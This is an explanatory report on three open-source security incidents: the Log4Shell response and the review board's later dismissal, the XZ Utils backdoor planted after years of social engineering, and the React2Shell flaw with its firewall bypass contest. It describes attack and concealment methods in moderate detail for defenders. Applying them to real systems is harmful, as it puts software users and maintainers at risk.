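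It isn't clear what happened on 1 December. One technology company found the activity in its records and judged it consistent with somebody testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration. The Board searched classified and public information and found no other use of the flaw before 9 December. Attackers were nine days ahead of the patch if the early activity counts as exploitation, and about a day ahead if it was only a test.

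A technology company recorded a jump in scanning less than two hours after the Log4Shell flaw became public. ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on* reports nearly a million attack attempts in the first 72 hours. Five days after disclosure, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second.

### Four more flaws in three weeks

After Log4Shell drew attention to Log4j, researchers searched it for other flaws and found four by the end of December. On 14 December the project announced another flaw that let attackers run code. A flaw in the old 1.2 version was disclosed the same day, and the only fix was to move to Log4j 2. The flaw announced on 18 December could make a program stop working. The last, announced on 28 December, mattered only if an attacker could already change the program's logging settings.

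An operator who had promptly installed version 2.15.0 had three more updates to consider before New Year. The later flaws were less dangerous than the first, but operators had to read about each one to find that out. The Board reported that the sequence caused confusion and "patching fatigue".

Two years later, the security company Veracode found 3.8% of the applications it studied still on version 2.17.0, one step short of the last fix of December 2021, as ITPro's *Log4j* reported. Veracode guessed that those teams had acted quickly on the famous flaw and then stopped paying attention. About 32% were still on version 1.2, which Apache had stopped supporting in August 2015. Version 1.2 does not have Log4Shell because it predates the JNDI lookups, but Apache disclosed three more critical flaws in it in January 2022, for a total of seven since support ended.

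### How thousands of people coordinated

Many defenders first heard about the flaw on Twitter. Researchers there posted signs of attack, new variants that could get past filters, and ways to block them. "No one in the industry was sleeping that weekend", one security executive told the Board. Germany's cybersecurity agency and its US counterpart, CISA, published warnings on 10 December. Google released a rule for its web application firewall the next day.

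On 13 December, CISA opened a website with guidance and a public list of affected products on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, and the Dutch national response team helped set up the list, and many other researchers added entries. Operators could look up the products they had bought, which partly made up for the lack of a customer list at Log4j.

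CISA also ran the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a new partnership with technology and security companies. Its members gave CISA 17 threat analyses days before publishing them, along with some material they never published. CISA opened several channels on Slack, a workplace chat service, including one where companies traded information about attacks and another for government agencies. One member company told the Board that the channels were most useful in the early days.

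Israel's cyber directorate combined its scans with data from internet providers and assigned staff to critical infrastructure companies. It credited these steps with closing the flaw relatively quickly. The British response team held a live question-and-answer session for defenders. On 22 December, agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint technical advice.

On 17 December CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks. Others followed its advice voluntarily. Stakeholders told the Board that they trusted the agency's guidance, even though in the rush it had also passed on unchecked advice and told readers to verify it themselves. CISA's influence came mostly from being well known and willing to collect other people's work in one place.

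### Too much advice and too many scans

The volume of well-meant help became a problem. Defenders had to sort through researchers' posts, alerts from vendors and governments, and press coverage while the recommended version kept changing. Newer guidance replaced some early stopgaps, so people did the work twice. The severity score did not show which of their own machines to fix first. Defenders told the Board they wanted authoritative guidance that their teams could act on.

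Researchers scanned the internet for vulnerable machines, and because their scans looked like attacks, many organisations could not tell whether they were under attack. One security company attributed a large part of the first wave of exploitation attempts to known researchers and security firms. Akamai estimated that about 57% of the activity it saw in the first week came from known malicious sources. The company GreyNoise offered defenders a free service for identifying harmless scans.

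The academics who scanned for Heartbleed had emailed the owners of vulnerable machines, which measurably sped up patching. If the researchers who scanned for Log4Shell had coordinated, a few of them could have done the scanning and shared the results with everyone else, but no one had the job of arranging that.

The work also took a lot of staff time. One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, roughly a year's work for 16 people. Organisations told the Board that the effort delayed other important tasks, including repairing other flaws. The Board also warned that exhaustion might drive people out of the profession.

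### Finding the library

The Board found that organisations responded best if they already knew where they used Log4j and had enough skilled staff, but few could respond at the necessary speed. The rest searched for Log4j by writing scripts, running scanners that CISA and others had built to find it, and having security testers probe machines by hand.

Searching was often not enough for software that a company had bought, because only the vendor could say whether the product contained Log4j and supply an update. Some customers still had doubts after the vendor reported a fix, because one application might depend on another that nobody had updated. The US government had no central inventory of the software its agencies used, and the Board recommended that CISA look into creating one.

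Software bills of materials, which list a program's components, had failed this test, but the Board still recommended that developers ship them with their software. It also recommended that the White House budget office set a timetable for requiring government suppliers to provide basic component information. The Board relayed industry experts' warning that cataloguing software this thoroughly could take too much labour, and added that the automated tools needed to make it practical did not exist.

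President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which contains the US requirement for these lists, on 12 May 2021, nearly seven months before Log4Shell became public. This contradicts ITPro, which credits the flaw with prompting the requirement, and Sonatype, a company that sells tools for managing open-source components, which gives a similar account. The requirement already existed on paper during the search but made no visible difference to it. Log4Shell may have done more to prompt the European rules that followed, the NIS2 Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act.

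A list of components also doesn't settle who should act on it. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) reports that many vulnerable components enter a program through another library, so no team in the organisation regards them as its own. After a warning, teams first have to agree whose job the update is.

Five years after Log4Shell, the technical problem was still unsolved too. Foojay's *Java4Shell* (2026), published in late November on a community site for Java developers, follows a newer Java flaw from a packaged application to the machine running it and shows where scanners stop. Laws requiring component lists seem to have advanced faster than anyone's ability to use the lists in an emergency.

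### Fewer break-ins than anyone expected

The Board expected to find serious damage because the flaw was so easy to use. But when it published its review in July 2022, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. It concluded that, "somewhat surprisingly", exploitation had been lower than many experts predicted.

The Board acknowledged that the evidence for this was thin, because many victims did not record or report break-ins. Security companies could offer only anecdotes. The Board had 90 days and relied on voluntary help. Nine of the organisations it approached declined or did not respond, including VMware, whose Horizon product had come under waves of attack since January 2022, and Sonatype, which has some of the best data on Log4j downloads. The Board did not reach makers of medical devices or home networking equipment.

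The review did find many attacks. Criminals installed programs that mine cryptocurrency at the victim's expense, and one security company investigated several ransomware cases between January and March 2022. Check Point, another security company, saw hackers working for a government use the flaw. More attacks became public after the review. IBM cites a CISA alert about Iranian hackers who got in through an unpatched VMware Horizon server and then reached the machine that controls logins for the whole network. IBM also says CISA listed Log4j as the flaw Chinese state hackers had used most since 2020. Spies usually try to stay hidden, so a review that depended on victims coming forward would have missed much of their work.

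The finding is probably right in a narrower sense, because the sudden wave of attacks that many people feared would shut down hospitals or power companies would have been hard to hide. It is less clear why no such wave came. The weekend of frantic patching may have prevented it. Attackers may also have found the flaw harder to use than it looked, because each product uses Log4j differently and an attack that works on one may fail on another. The attacks on Horizon fit that explanation, since criminals had reason to concentrate on a widely sold product once they had a method that worked. The Board's evidence cannot distinguish between the two explanations, so the lack of such a wave is weak proof that the response was fast enough.

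### The tail after five years

The Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. Sonatype runs Maven Central, the main public store of Java libraries, and counts how many Log4j downloads are of vulnerable versions. The share was nearly half in January 2022, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. It was 40% later that year and 13% in 2024, according to SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later*. In 2025 it was again 13%, or about 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads, so the decline appears to have stopped.

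The 2024 figure of 13% is a share of downloads, although SC Media described it as a share of "active Log4j installations". Automated systems may download the same file every time they rebuild a program, so one neglected project can account for thousands of downloads, while a machine that has run untouched since 2020 adds none. The 13% therefore reflects how often people still put the flaw into new builds, and it is a poor guide to how many old systems contain it.

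Data from running programs gives a similar number. Contrast Security, which monitors applications, found in late 2024 that 12% of Java applications used vulnerable versions of Log4j, according to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*. Some of those applications received more than 4,000 probes a month. Contrast sells protection against such attacks, and its sample may not represent Java programs in general. Even so, a 12% share three years after the patch is consistent with the Board's forecast.

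The share of Log4j downloads that were vulnerable in 2025 varied widely among the ten countries with the most developers. It was 29% in India and 28% in China, but 9% in the United States and 8% in France and Brazil. The fixed version is free everywhere, so the gap probably reflects how companies maintain their software. Sonatype attributes the vulnerable downloads to developers copying old build files into new projects, security tools issuing long lists of warnings without recommending a specific upgrade, and managers rewarding new features over maintenance.

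Log4j is still one of the better cases among the Java libraries whose downloads Sonatype counted this way. For jdom2, which reads and writes a common data format, a fix came out in 2021, the same year as Log4j's. In 2025 developers downloaded the vulnerable version more than 371 million times, 58% of all jdom2 downloads. That flaw is less urgent because it can only crash a program. For version 2.6 of commons-lang, a set of general-purpose Java functions, over 99% of downloads in the months after the fix were still vulnerable, because developers who want the fix must move to a newer generation of the library and do extensive rewriting. Publicity and a fix that most programs could adopt without much rewriting seem to have helped Log4j a great deal.

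Intruders were still finding the remaining copies in 2026. In October, *Пятилетняя дыра открыла хакеру доступ к серверам с 6,8 миллиона документов* (Antipov, 2026) reported that an intruder had used the flaw to reach servers holding 6.8 million documents. The intruder knew how the database was organised and looked through its contents, but investigators had not found signs of mass copying.

Researchers also continue to report new flaws in Log4j. One reported in August 2026 could in theory let an attacker run code. In *A Reported Log4j RCE Is More Complicated Than It Looks*, Sonatype judged it much less dangerous in practice than it sounded. Such reports still take up time, since defenders have to find the library before they can decide whether to worry.

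### What became of the Board

The Board that wrote this history no longer has any members. Biden's executive order of May 2021 created it, loosely on the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Its members were government officials and experts from companies, and its first review covered Log4j. The second covered Lapsus$, a hacking group, and the third a 2023 break-in at Microsoft in which Chinese hackers stole tens of thousands of emails from senior US officials. The third review criticised Microsoft's security culture, and the company's chief executive responded by telling all staff to put security first, according to *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025) by Jeff Greene, who led the team that drafted the executive order and later sat on the Board.

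On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, his administration dismissed the members of all advisory committees that reported to the Department of Homeland Security (SecureWorld, 2025). The Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese hackers who had broken into US telephone companies, and never finished the investigation. Experts warned that the firings could make it harder for companies to decide where to spend their security budgets (Vasquez, 2025).

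In April 2023 the department had published a draft bill, DHS's *To establish the Cyber Safety Review Board, and for other purposes* (2023), which would have written the Board into law. But the executive order was still the Board's only legal basis when its members lost their posts. Trump left that order in force while repealing others on cybersecurity, so his administration could appoint new members at any time, but by September 2025 it had not done so. Barnabi reports in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* that a group of senators, including Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, urged the department to re-establish the Board.

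Greene wants the Board back with some changes. He would limit it to reviewing specific incidents, and he thinks the Log4j review probably qualifies, though he considers it "a close call". He would also give the Board a limited power to demand information, which it could have used to get answers from the companies that declined to help with the Log4j review.

His account also shows a drawback of placing an investigator close to a coordinator. The Board sent its recommendations through the director of CISA, and many companies regarded the two as one body. During the response to Salt Typhoon in late 2024, some victims feared that whatever they told CISA would reach the Board. Greene, then at CISA, spent much of his time assuring them that it would not. CISA's role in the Log4j response had depended on companies volunteering information within hours. If they had expected investigators to read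 the Slack channels, they would probably have written less. Greene proposes moving the Board's staff out of CISA, perhaps to the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, and barring the Board from seeing what companies tell agencies during an emergency.

Congress has returned to the idea, with AI now included. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate cyberattacks carried out with AI and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill followed in November that would create a review board for both cybersecurity and AI and strengthen coordination between CISA and technology companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

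CISA has since shrunk. According to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026), about 1,000 of its workers had left by September 2026, and three senior House Democrats introduced a bill that would require the agency to assess whether it still has the staff it needs.

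## XZ Utils, 2024: a planted backdoor caught by one engineer

Heartbleed and Log4Shell began as honest mistakes, but the flaw in XZ Utils, a set of tools and a library for compressing files, was deliberate. Someone spent more than two years earning the trust of the volunteer who maintained the project, then in February 2024 added a backdoor, a hidden way in that would have let them run commands on many Linux machines without logging in. Andres Freund, a database developer with no connection to the project, found it less than five weeks after its release.

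### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, mostly alone. In 2022, eight years after companies began paying for work on OpenSSL, he still called XZ Utils "an unpaid hobby project". Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the events from mailing lists and code records. On 29 October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless settings file, followed by small, useful patches. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept them, and a "Dennis Ens" joined in a month later. Collin apologised, and on 8 June he explained that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. Two weeks later Ens told him to know his limits and hand over part of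 the work. By the end of the month Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the complainers' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in data breaches, so they were probably fake. Freund, who maintains open-source software himself, found the emails ordinary. He said on a podcast for engineers that he had seen people behave worse under their real names (Leventhal and Cantrill, 2024).

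By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly and, according to The Intercept (2024), without anyone else's approval. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) examined the project's 1,020 code changes and 307 mailing-list messages. Only eight changes were malicious. Most of Tan's contributions were documentation and translation, which built a record of steady work and attracted little scrutiny.

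Tan also took over the channels through which a warning might have come. In March 2023 Tan redirected the bug reports from Google's automated testing service, and in January 2024 Tan moved the project's website to an address Tan controlled. Nine days before the backdoor became public, Collin proposed listing Tan as a maintainer of the compression code in the Linux kernel. Cox sees no sign that Collin acted in bad faith.

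### From a compression library to remote login

The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH does not itself use XZ Utils, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to tell systemd, the program that starts services on Linux, when OpenSSH is ready. The systemd library that does this loaded the XZ library, so code from XZ Utils ran inside OpenSSH.

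Tan disguised most of the backdoor as compressed test files and put them in the public code. The script that activated it was only in the packaged releases that distributions download. Release packages often contain extra generated files, so the difference did not look odd, and anyone who read only the public code would have found nothing that activated the backdoor. Only someone who held a particular secret key could use it, which investigators took several days after the disclosure to establish.

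Version 5.6.0 came out on 24 February 2024. Nader (2024) measured it unpacking files 60% faster and recommended it in Ubuntu's bug tracker. Tan wrote to a Fedora packager to get it adopted in Fedora.

On 4 March, errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, began to appear in Red Hat's distributions. Five days later, Tan published version 5.6.1 with a repaired backdoor and a false explanation for the errors. Meanwhile, another developer had proposed reducing what systemd loads, which would have cut the backdoor's route to OpenSSH. Systemd's maintainers accepted the change on 5 March. Kevin Beaumont, who had helped build the public list of products affected by Log4Shell, suspects that this change made the attackers hurry. Freund thinks so too, partly because version 5.6.0 contained test files that no test used.

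### Half a second

Freund works on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft. In March 2024 he was measuring whether a colleague's patch slowed the database by 1 or 2%, which required an otherwise idle machine, but OpenSSH kept using the processor in short bursts. Login attempts from strangers on the internet are normal, but these were failing immediately and should have used almost no processor time. He traced the time to the XZ library, in code without the usual function names. He remembered that the debugging tool Valgrind had reported errors in the same place some weeks earlier, after a routine update.

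Freund told DeGrippo (2024), in *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln*, that the popular story of him noticing that logins took half a second too long is partly a myth. Logins had slowed from about 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, but he measured that later and used it to test whether the backdoor was active, because the backdoor switched itself off in many situations where an investigator might examine it.

Freund took a few days to trace the strange symptom and report it. At first he blamed Debian's packaging, since a copy he built from the public code behaved normally. Once he had found the malicious script in the project's own releases, he checked who had added the test files. He could not report the backdoor to the project's security contact, as is usual, because that contact was Tan.

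### One day of secrecy

Freund sent a preliminary report to Debian and then wrote to the distributions' private mailing list on 28 March. The same day, Red Hat assigned a CVE identifier and Debian went back to an older version of XZ Utils. Freund published *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) on the oss-security list at 15:51 UTC on 29 March.

Some list members wanted to publish at once rather than wait even one day, and the list had no clear policy for a planted backdoor. Solar Designer, who proposed the delay, explained that it let distributions quietly prepare replacements, so that users could simply install an update when they heard the news. Nobody knew how the culprits would react once exposed. CERT/CC and CISA were also coordinating their own responses, and he did not want to interfere.

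The security researcher Tavis Ormandy would have discussed the backdoor publicly immediately. He asked whether an organisation outside the list would be grateful for the delay if somebody broke into its systems that day. Bo Anderson thought the list had handled this case acceptably but agreed that many people who needed to know were not on it. Freund said he would have hesitated to write to the list if distributions got no time to prepare.

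Ormandy's objection is stronger for a backdoor than for an ordinary flaw, because whoever planted it may already be using it. But distributions only had to return to an older version, so a day was enough, and a longer embargo would have been hard to defend.

Several distributions had already shipped the bad versions, nearly all in editions for testers and enthusiasts:

- Debian had them in its testing, unstable and experimental editions but, as far as it knew, in no stable one, according to Bonaccorso (2024), in *Debian Security Advisory DSA-5649-1*.
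- openSUSE's Tumbleweed and MicroOS carried them from 7 to 28 March, as Meissner (2024), in *openSUSE addresses supply chain attack against xz compression library*, reported.
- Red Hat told people to stop using Fedora Rawhide, the development edition, immediately. Some testers of Fedora 40 had received version 5.6.0 too, but Red Hat thought the backdoor did not work there.
- Kali Linux, which security testers use, was exposed for three days, according to The Stack.
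- Arch Linux shipped the bad versions but does not connect OpenSSH to systemd, so the backdoor could not have reached logins there.

CERT-EU, the response team for the EU's institutions, listed Ubuntu, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and Amazon Linux among the distributions that said they were unaffected. These distributions run a large share of the world's servers, which were therefore spared. CyberScoop reported that CISA's visible response was an alert pointing to Red Hat's warning.

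GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and restored Collin's on 2 April. Collin published clean versions on 29 May, according to Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, his own page about the incident. In August 2025 researchers at the security company Binarly found the backdoor still present in several old Debian images on Docker Hub, a site for sharing ready-made systems. Debian declined to remove them and called them historical artifacts, according to Wikipedia's *XZ Utils backdoor*.

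### Did openness work, or was it luck?

People who trust open source can point out that Freund needed nobody's permission to investigate, although he had no role in XZ Utils, OpenSSH or systemd and did not work in security. He could download the release, compare it with the public code and look up who had added each file. With a closed product, he could have measured the slowdown but would have had to persuade the vendor to look for the cause.

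Other people also hindered the attackers without knowing it. Fedora had recently changed a setting for building its software, which is why Valgrind reported errors there, and the systemd developer was only trying to load less code. Testing editions give new software to people who run unusual configurations and notice odd behaviour, weeks or months before it reaches users such as banks. No agency or security company is known to have been looking at XZ Utils. Freund added that people have caught other attempts to plant backdoors earlier in the process.

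Cantrill went further and suggested that open code had forced the attackers into the elaborate concealment that slowed the logins. Freund disagreed. The slowness came from how the backdoor, once running, searched for the functions it was meant to replace. He thought the attackers could have put everything in the public code and nobody would have noticed.

On the day of the disclosure, Freund wrote in a comment under *A backdoor in xz* (2024), on the Linux news site LWN, that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences". In another release cycle he would have been reviewing code instead of measuring speed. He had turned off a processor feature that would have made the bursts shorter. If he had not also disabled password logins, he might have attributed the extra work to password checks. He had seen the Valgrind errors weeks before and silenced them, as others had. Version 5.6.1 removed those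 errors, and Freund doubts that he would have found the backdoor if Debian had already adopted that version. Debian did so on 27 March, the day before his report.

Any estimate of how long the backdoor would otherwise have lasted is a guess. Freund doubted that it would have been years, and thought someone investigating a break-in would most likely have found it. He was much less sure about a case where the attackers had cut the delay to a few milliseconds. Thomas Roccia, a Microsoft security researcher, asked how many similar backdoors nobody has detected. Nobody can tell from this one discovery, because any backdoors that were missed remain unknown.

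Luck seems to explain the discovery better than open code does. Open code helped a great deal afterwards, when it took only days to prove the suspicion and about one more day for a handful of distributions to withdraw the software. But the code had been just as open during the two years in which Tan was taking over, and nobody used that to check on Tan. Four days after the release of 5.6.0, a change with a deliberate typo disabled one of the tool's security protections, and Cox thinks Collin probably reviewed and approved it without spotting the typo.

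### Who Jia Tan was, and who checks the next one

No one has publicly established who Jia Tan was, and *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) still treats the name as a pseudonym. Many people suspected an intelligence agency because the operation was long and skilled, but that is an inference. Freund thought that several people had worked on it, some less experienced than others. Amateur detectives studied the time zones recorded with Tan's code changes. Colomar (2024) checked a few entries that did not fit the pattern, found that they were "a red herring" and concluded that Tan's own actions consistently showed a clock eight hours ahead of UTC. Chris Down pointed out on the same mailing list that nobody validates those times, so they prove little. He called the search an "identity witch hunt". Roccia doubted that anyone would ever know who Tan was.

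Others soon recognised the method. In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, reported a similar suspicious pattern in two popular projects outside the foundation and warned their leaders and CISA, according to an alert that Solar Designer passed on. Knowing what to look for is a better defence than relying on someone to notice a slow login. Freund advises maintainers to treat pressure to give up control as a serious warning sign.

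That advice does not help against attackers who skip the slow work of gaining trust. *AOMEI Backupper Compromised in Short-Burst Supply Chain Campaign* (Arghire, October 2026) described how someone had tampered with a commercial backup program several times, for short periods, to deliver a backdoor to its users. Such short periods leave a curious user little time to notice the tampering.

Checks on maintainers have changed less than the software has. Collin reviewed almost three years of changes, and a long-standing contributor became the second maintainer. Przymus and Durieux counted 322 people active in the project after the disclosure, up from 19 developers in the weeks before it. They also list concrete changes elsewhere: systemd loads fewer libraries, OpenSSH's developers looked for a way to make the distributions' modification unnecessary, and volunteers wrote tools to scan packages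 for backdoors. Their examples for vetting people are much vaguer. They say vetting is difficult because Tan seemed to be a keen and skilled contributor, and a maintainer who treats such people as suspects will lose their help.

*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a government summit on software supply chains in July 2025 said they wanted to know who had developed the software they use. Knowing the developer's name would not have helped much with XZ Utils. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) proposes watching for combinations of social and technical signals, but Tan had written over 500 patches across several projects, a better record than most honest newcomers have.

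*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* considers a rule under which two of three parties, such as a maintainer, a distribution and an outside auditor, must approve each release. Under that rule, someone else would have had to inspect what Tan published. The paper tests the rule only in simulations and does not replay the XZ attack. The rule also needs people with time to inspect releases, and Tan was the person who offered help when Collin needed it in 2022.

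Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make this kind of attack easier, because the models can produce believable contributions in bulk. They suggest crediting automated changes to the tool instead of the person who submits them, so that nobody can build a reputation that way. Tan appears to have used automatic translation for some of the work that earned Collin's trust.

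## React2Shell, 2025: four days from report to patch, hours from patch to attack

Unlike the XZ backdoor, which Linux distributions withdrew before it did any known harm, React2Shell was already present on hundreds of thousands of live websites when a researcher reported it in November 2025. Most of the sites' owners learned of the flaw only when it was made public, and attackers were trying to exploit it within hours. Many sites were safe anyway, because the companies that carried their traffic had already begun blocking the attack.

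### One request, no password

React is a library for building web pages. Meta created it and handed it to an independent foundation in October 2025. Most of React runs in the visitor's browser, but a newer feature, React Server Components, lets the website's server do part of the work. The server unpacks data that the browser sends, and the vulnerable versions did not check that data properly. Someone without an account could make the server run their code by sending one specially written request. The flaw got the maximum severity score of 10.0, as Log4Shell had.

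Sites that used React only in the browser were not affected, so React's popularity is a poor guide to the danger. The Record reported that the software was in 50 million websites, but that is probably closer to the number that used React at all. Sylvie Mayer, who helped find the flaw, scanned 4 million domains before the announcement and estimates on sylvie.fyi that about 2% of them ran Next.js, a framework built on React. Only newer versions of Next.js were vulnerable. The security company Wiz found vulnerable copies in 39% of cloud environments, according to Security Boulevard's *RondoDox Botnet Operators Set React2Shell Flaw in Their Sights* (2026). That figure counts customers with at least one vulnerable copy, so it is not a good measure of how many websites were at risk.

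Most of the attention went to Next.js, which the hosting company Vercel maintains. Next.js carries its own copy of React's code and does not list React as a component in the usual way, so many tools for checking components did not flag it. Operators had faced much the same difficulty with Log4j. Next.js received a separate CVE identifier so that the tools would catch it, as Davidson, the flaw's main finder, explains in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025). That identifier now counts as a duplicate, which Davidson grants is technically correct.

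### Four days of preparation

Lachlan Davidson noticed odd behaviour in the way websites used React and asked about it in a group chat. Mayer recalls that nobody there expected much, because they assumed somebody would already have found any serious flaw. Mayer spent about 36 hours on it and Davidson well over a hundred before he got a server to run his code. The two friends then signed a paper agreement that Davidson would report the flaw to Meta and that neither would help anyone else reproduce it without the other's consent.

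The dates up to publication come from React (2025), the React team's announcement, and the planned hour of publication comes from Mayer. The later times come from Cloudflare (2025), the security company Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), and *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) by JPCERT/CC, Japan's national response team.

| Date in 2025 (hours in UTC) | Event |
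|---|---|
| 29 November | Davidson reports the flaw through Meta's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such reports |
| 30 November | Meta confirms the flaw and starts work on a fix with the React team |
| 1 December | The React team has a fix and begins testing it with hosting companies and affected projects |
| 3 December, about 15:00 | The React team publishes the patch and the CVE identifier |
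| 3 December, within hours | Cloudflare and Amazon see the first attempts to exploit the flaw |
| 4 December, 21:30 | Rapid7 confirms that a working exploit is public |
| 5 December, 06:52 | An attacker installs a cryptocurrency miner on a server in a case that JPCERT/CC later studied |
| 5 December, 08:47 to 09:12 | A change at Cloudflare causes an outage |
| 5 December, 15:00 | CISA adds the flaw to its KEV catalogue |

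The React2Shell patch came four days after the report, faster than OpenSSL's six days for Heartbleed and Apache's sixteen for Log4Shell. Davidson wrote in *The React2Shell Story* that Meta reproduced and confirmed his report in around 17 hours, on a weekend.

Meta and Vercel spent much of the remaining time briefing other companies. Vercel's technology chief, Talha Tariq, used personal relationships to reach security leaders at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, according to CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*. Makers of web application firewalls also got advance notice so they could write rules to block the attack. These warnings came from the people preparing the fix, unlike the private warnings Cloudflare and Akamai received about Heartbleed in 2014.

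The flaw seems to have stayed secret until it was announced. Singh, Yadav and colleagues recorded traffic to two blocks of otherwise unused internet addresses that answer anyone who connects. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026) reports no exploit traffic before the announcement and a rapid rise after it. The two blocks held only 635 addresses, so they would have caught mass scanning but probably not an attacker with a short list of targets.

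People outside the circle of large companies heard later. About four hours after publication, Jan Schaumann, who had no connection to React or Meta, posted the news to the oss-security mailing list, where Freund had announced the XZ backdoor. He wrote in *CVE-2025-55182* (2025) that he was posting it because he hadn't seen the team do so.

### What "within hours" meant

The React team and Davidson held back the technical details to give people time to patch. About 30 hours later, a researcher known as maple3142 published the first working exploit by anyone other than the finders, and Davidson released his own several hours after that.

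Fake exploits circulated in the meantime. They worked only on sites whose developers had deliberately exposed dangerous functions, which normal sites don't do. Reputable publications repeated them anyway, and Mayer saw new scanning tools that wrongly reported vulnerable sites as safe.

The firewall rules may have shortened the 30 hours. Several people who had worked alongside maple3142 told Mayer that the rules Amazon published gave them a big clue. This account is second-hand, but a filter's rules have to specify what it blocks, so attackers can learn from rules published for customers. Log4j's developers had the same problem when they fixed the flaw in public code.

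Amazon attributed early attempts to Earth Lamia and Jackpot Panda, two groups it links to the Chinese state. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* more cautiously refers to "Asian-nexus" groups. Cloudflare saw them search for vulnerable sites in Taiwan, Xinjiang, Vietnam, Japan and New Zealand while excluding Chinese addresses. One of their targets was a national authority that oversees trade in uranium and nuclear fuel.

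These attempts began about a day before a working exploit was public. The groups may have built their own exploits or used the fake ones, so some early attempts were probably harmless. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 React2Shell vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) dates the first exploitation it detected to 5 December and attributes most of the successful cases to testers probing organisations' defences. The break-ins with reliable dates therefore start nearly two days after the patch, which is very little time for an organisation that first has to find the software in its systems.

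On a server that JPCERT/CC studied, the first cryptocurrency miner arrived about nine hours after Rapid7 confirmed the public exploit. Over the next two days, other attackers added backdoors and remote-control tools, and more than 100 IP addresses sent it suspicious requests. On the evening of 7 December, somebody replaced the website with a warning in four languages that it had this flaw and needed a patch immediately. The organisation learned of the break-ins only when a user reported the defacement. JPCERT/CC advises operators to check for intruders as well as patch, since a defaced site may also have been compromised in more serious, less visible ways.

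### Blocking attacks on behalf of customers

Cloudflare switched on its rules for both free and paying customers and set them to block by default. Between 3 and 11 December the rules matched 582 million requests. Many of those were not attacks, since several of the most common tool names in the traffic belonged to security scanners and corporate security teams. Vercel blocked over 6 million attempts in the weeks after disclosure, 2.3 million of them in the busiest 24 hours, according to its *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025). These filters covered even sites whose owners did not know about the flaw.

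Filters are easier to get past than patches. On disclosure day, Mayer and Davidson tried their exploit against companies that pay for vulnerability reports, but Cloudflare's filter blocked it. By that night Mayer had found a bypass. The pair used it to submit several more reports, then sent the details privately to Cloudflare before going to bed.

Vercel turned this kind of effort into a contest, offering $50,000 for each new way past its firewall, and 116 researchers took part. The company counts 20 techniques and says it shipped 20 updates in 48 hours. Mayer says it paid for 23, including five from Mayer and Davidson, who would have earned $250,000 at the advertised rate. Tariq called the contest the "best million dollars spent". The number of bypasses suggests that skilled attackers would soon have got past the first version of the filter. The contest helped Vercel close many of the holes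 before any known attack used them.

Accounts differ on how well Vercel's customers were protected if an attacker got past its firewall. Its chief executive said publicly that they were still safe, because Vercel had a second defence in the system that runs customers' code. But when Mayer tested a site hosted there on 4 December, the exploit worked once it was past the firewall. Both could be right if the second defence was added after that test or did not yet cover every site. Vercel described the second defence publicly only on 19 December, and said its data showed the firewall had been extremely effective. Mayer confirms that the exploit could not run on Cloudflare's own hosting platform.

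The filters also did not protect companies that ran Next.js on their own machines without one in front, and these companies remained exposed until they installed the patch. The React team told users not to depend on their hosting company's protection, and Cloudflare also wrote that filtering was no substitute for patching.

### The outage on 5 December

Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each request in memory while it checks for attacks. To protect more React users, the company began raising that amount from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, the most that Next.js accepts by default. It rolled out the change gradually, as usual. Engineers then noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. They turned the tool off because customers did not depend on it.

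They did this through a different system, which sends changes to every server within seconds. In an older version of Cloudflare's software, turning off that kind of rule triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. From 08:47 UTC the affected servers answered nearly every request with an error. Automated alerts had gone off by 08:50, engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later. The 25-minute failure affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

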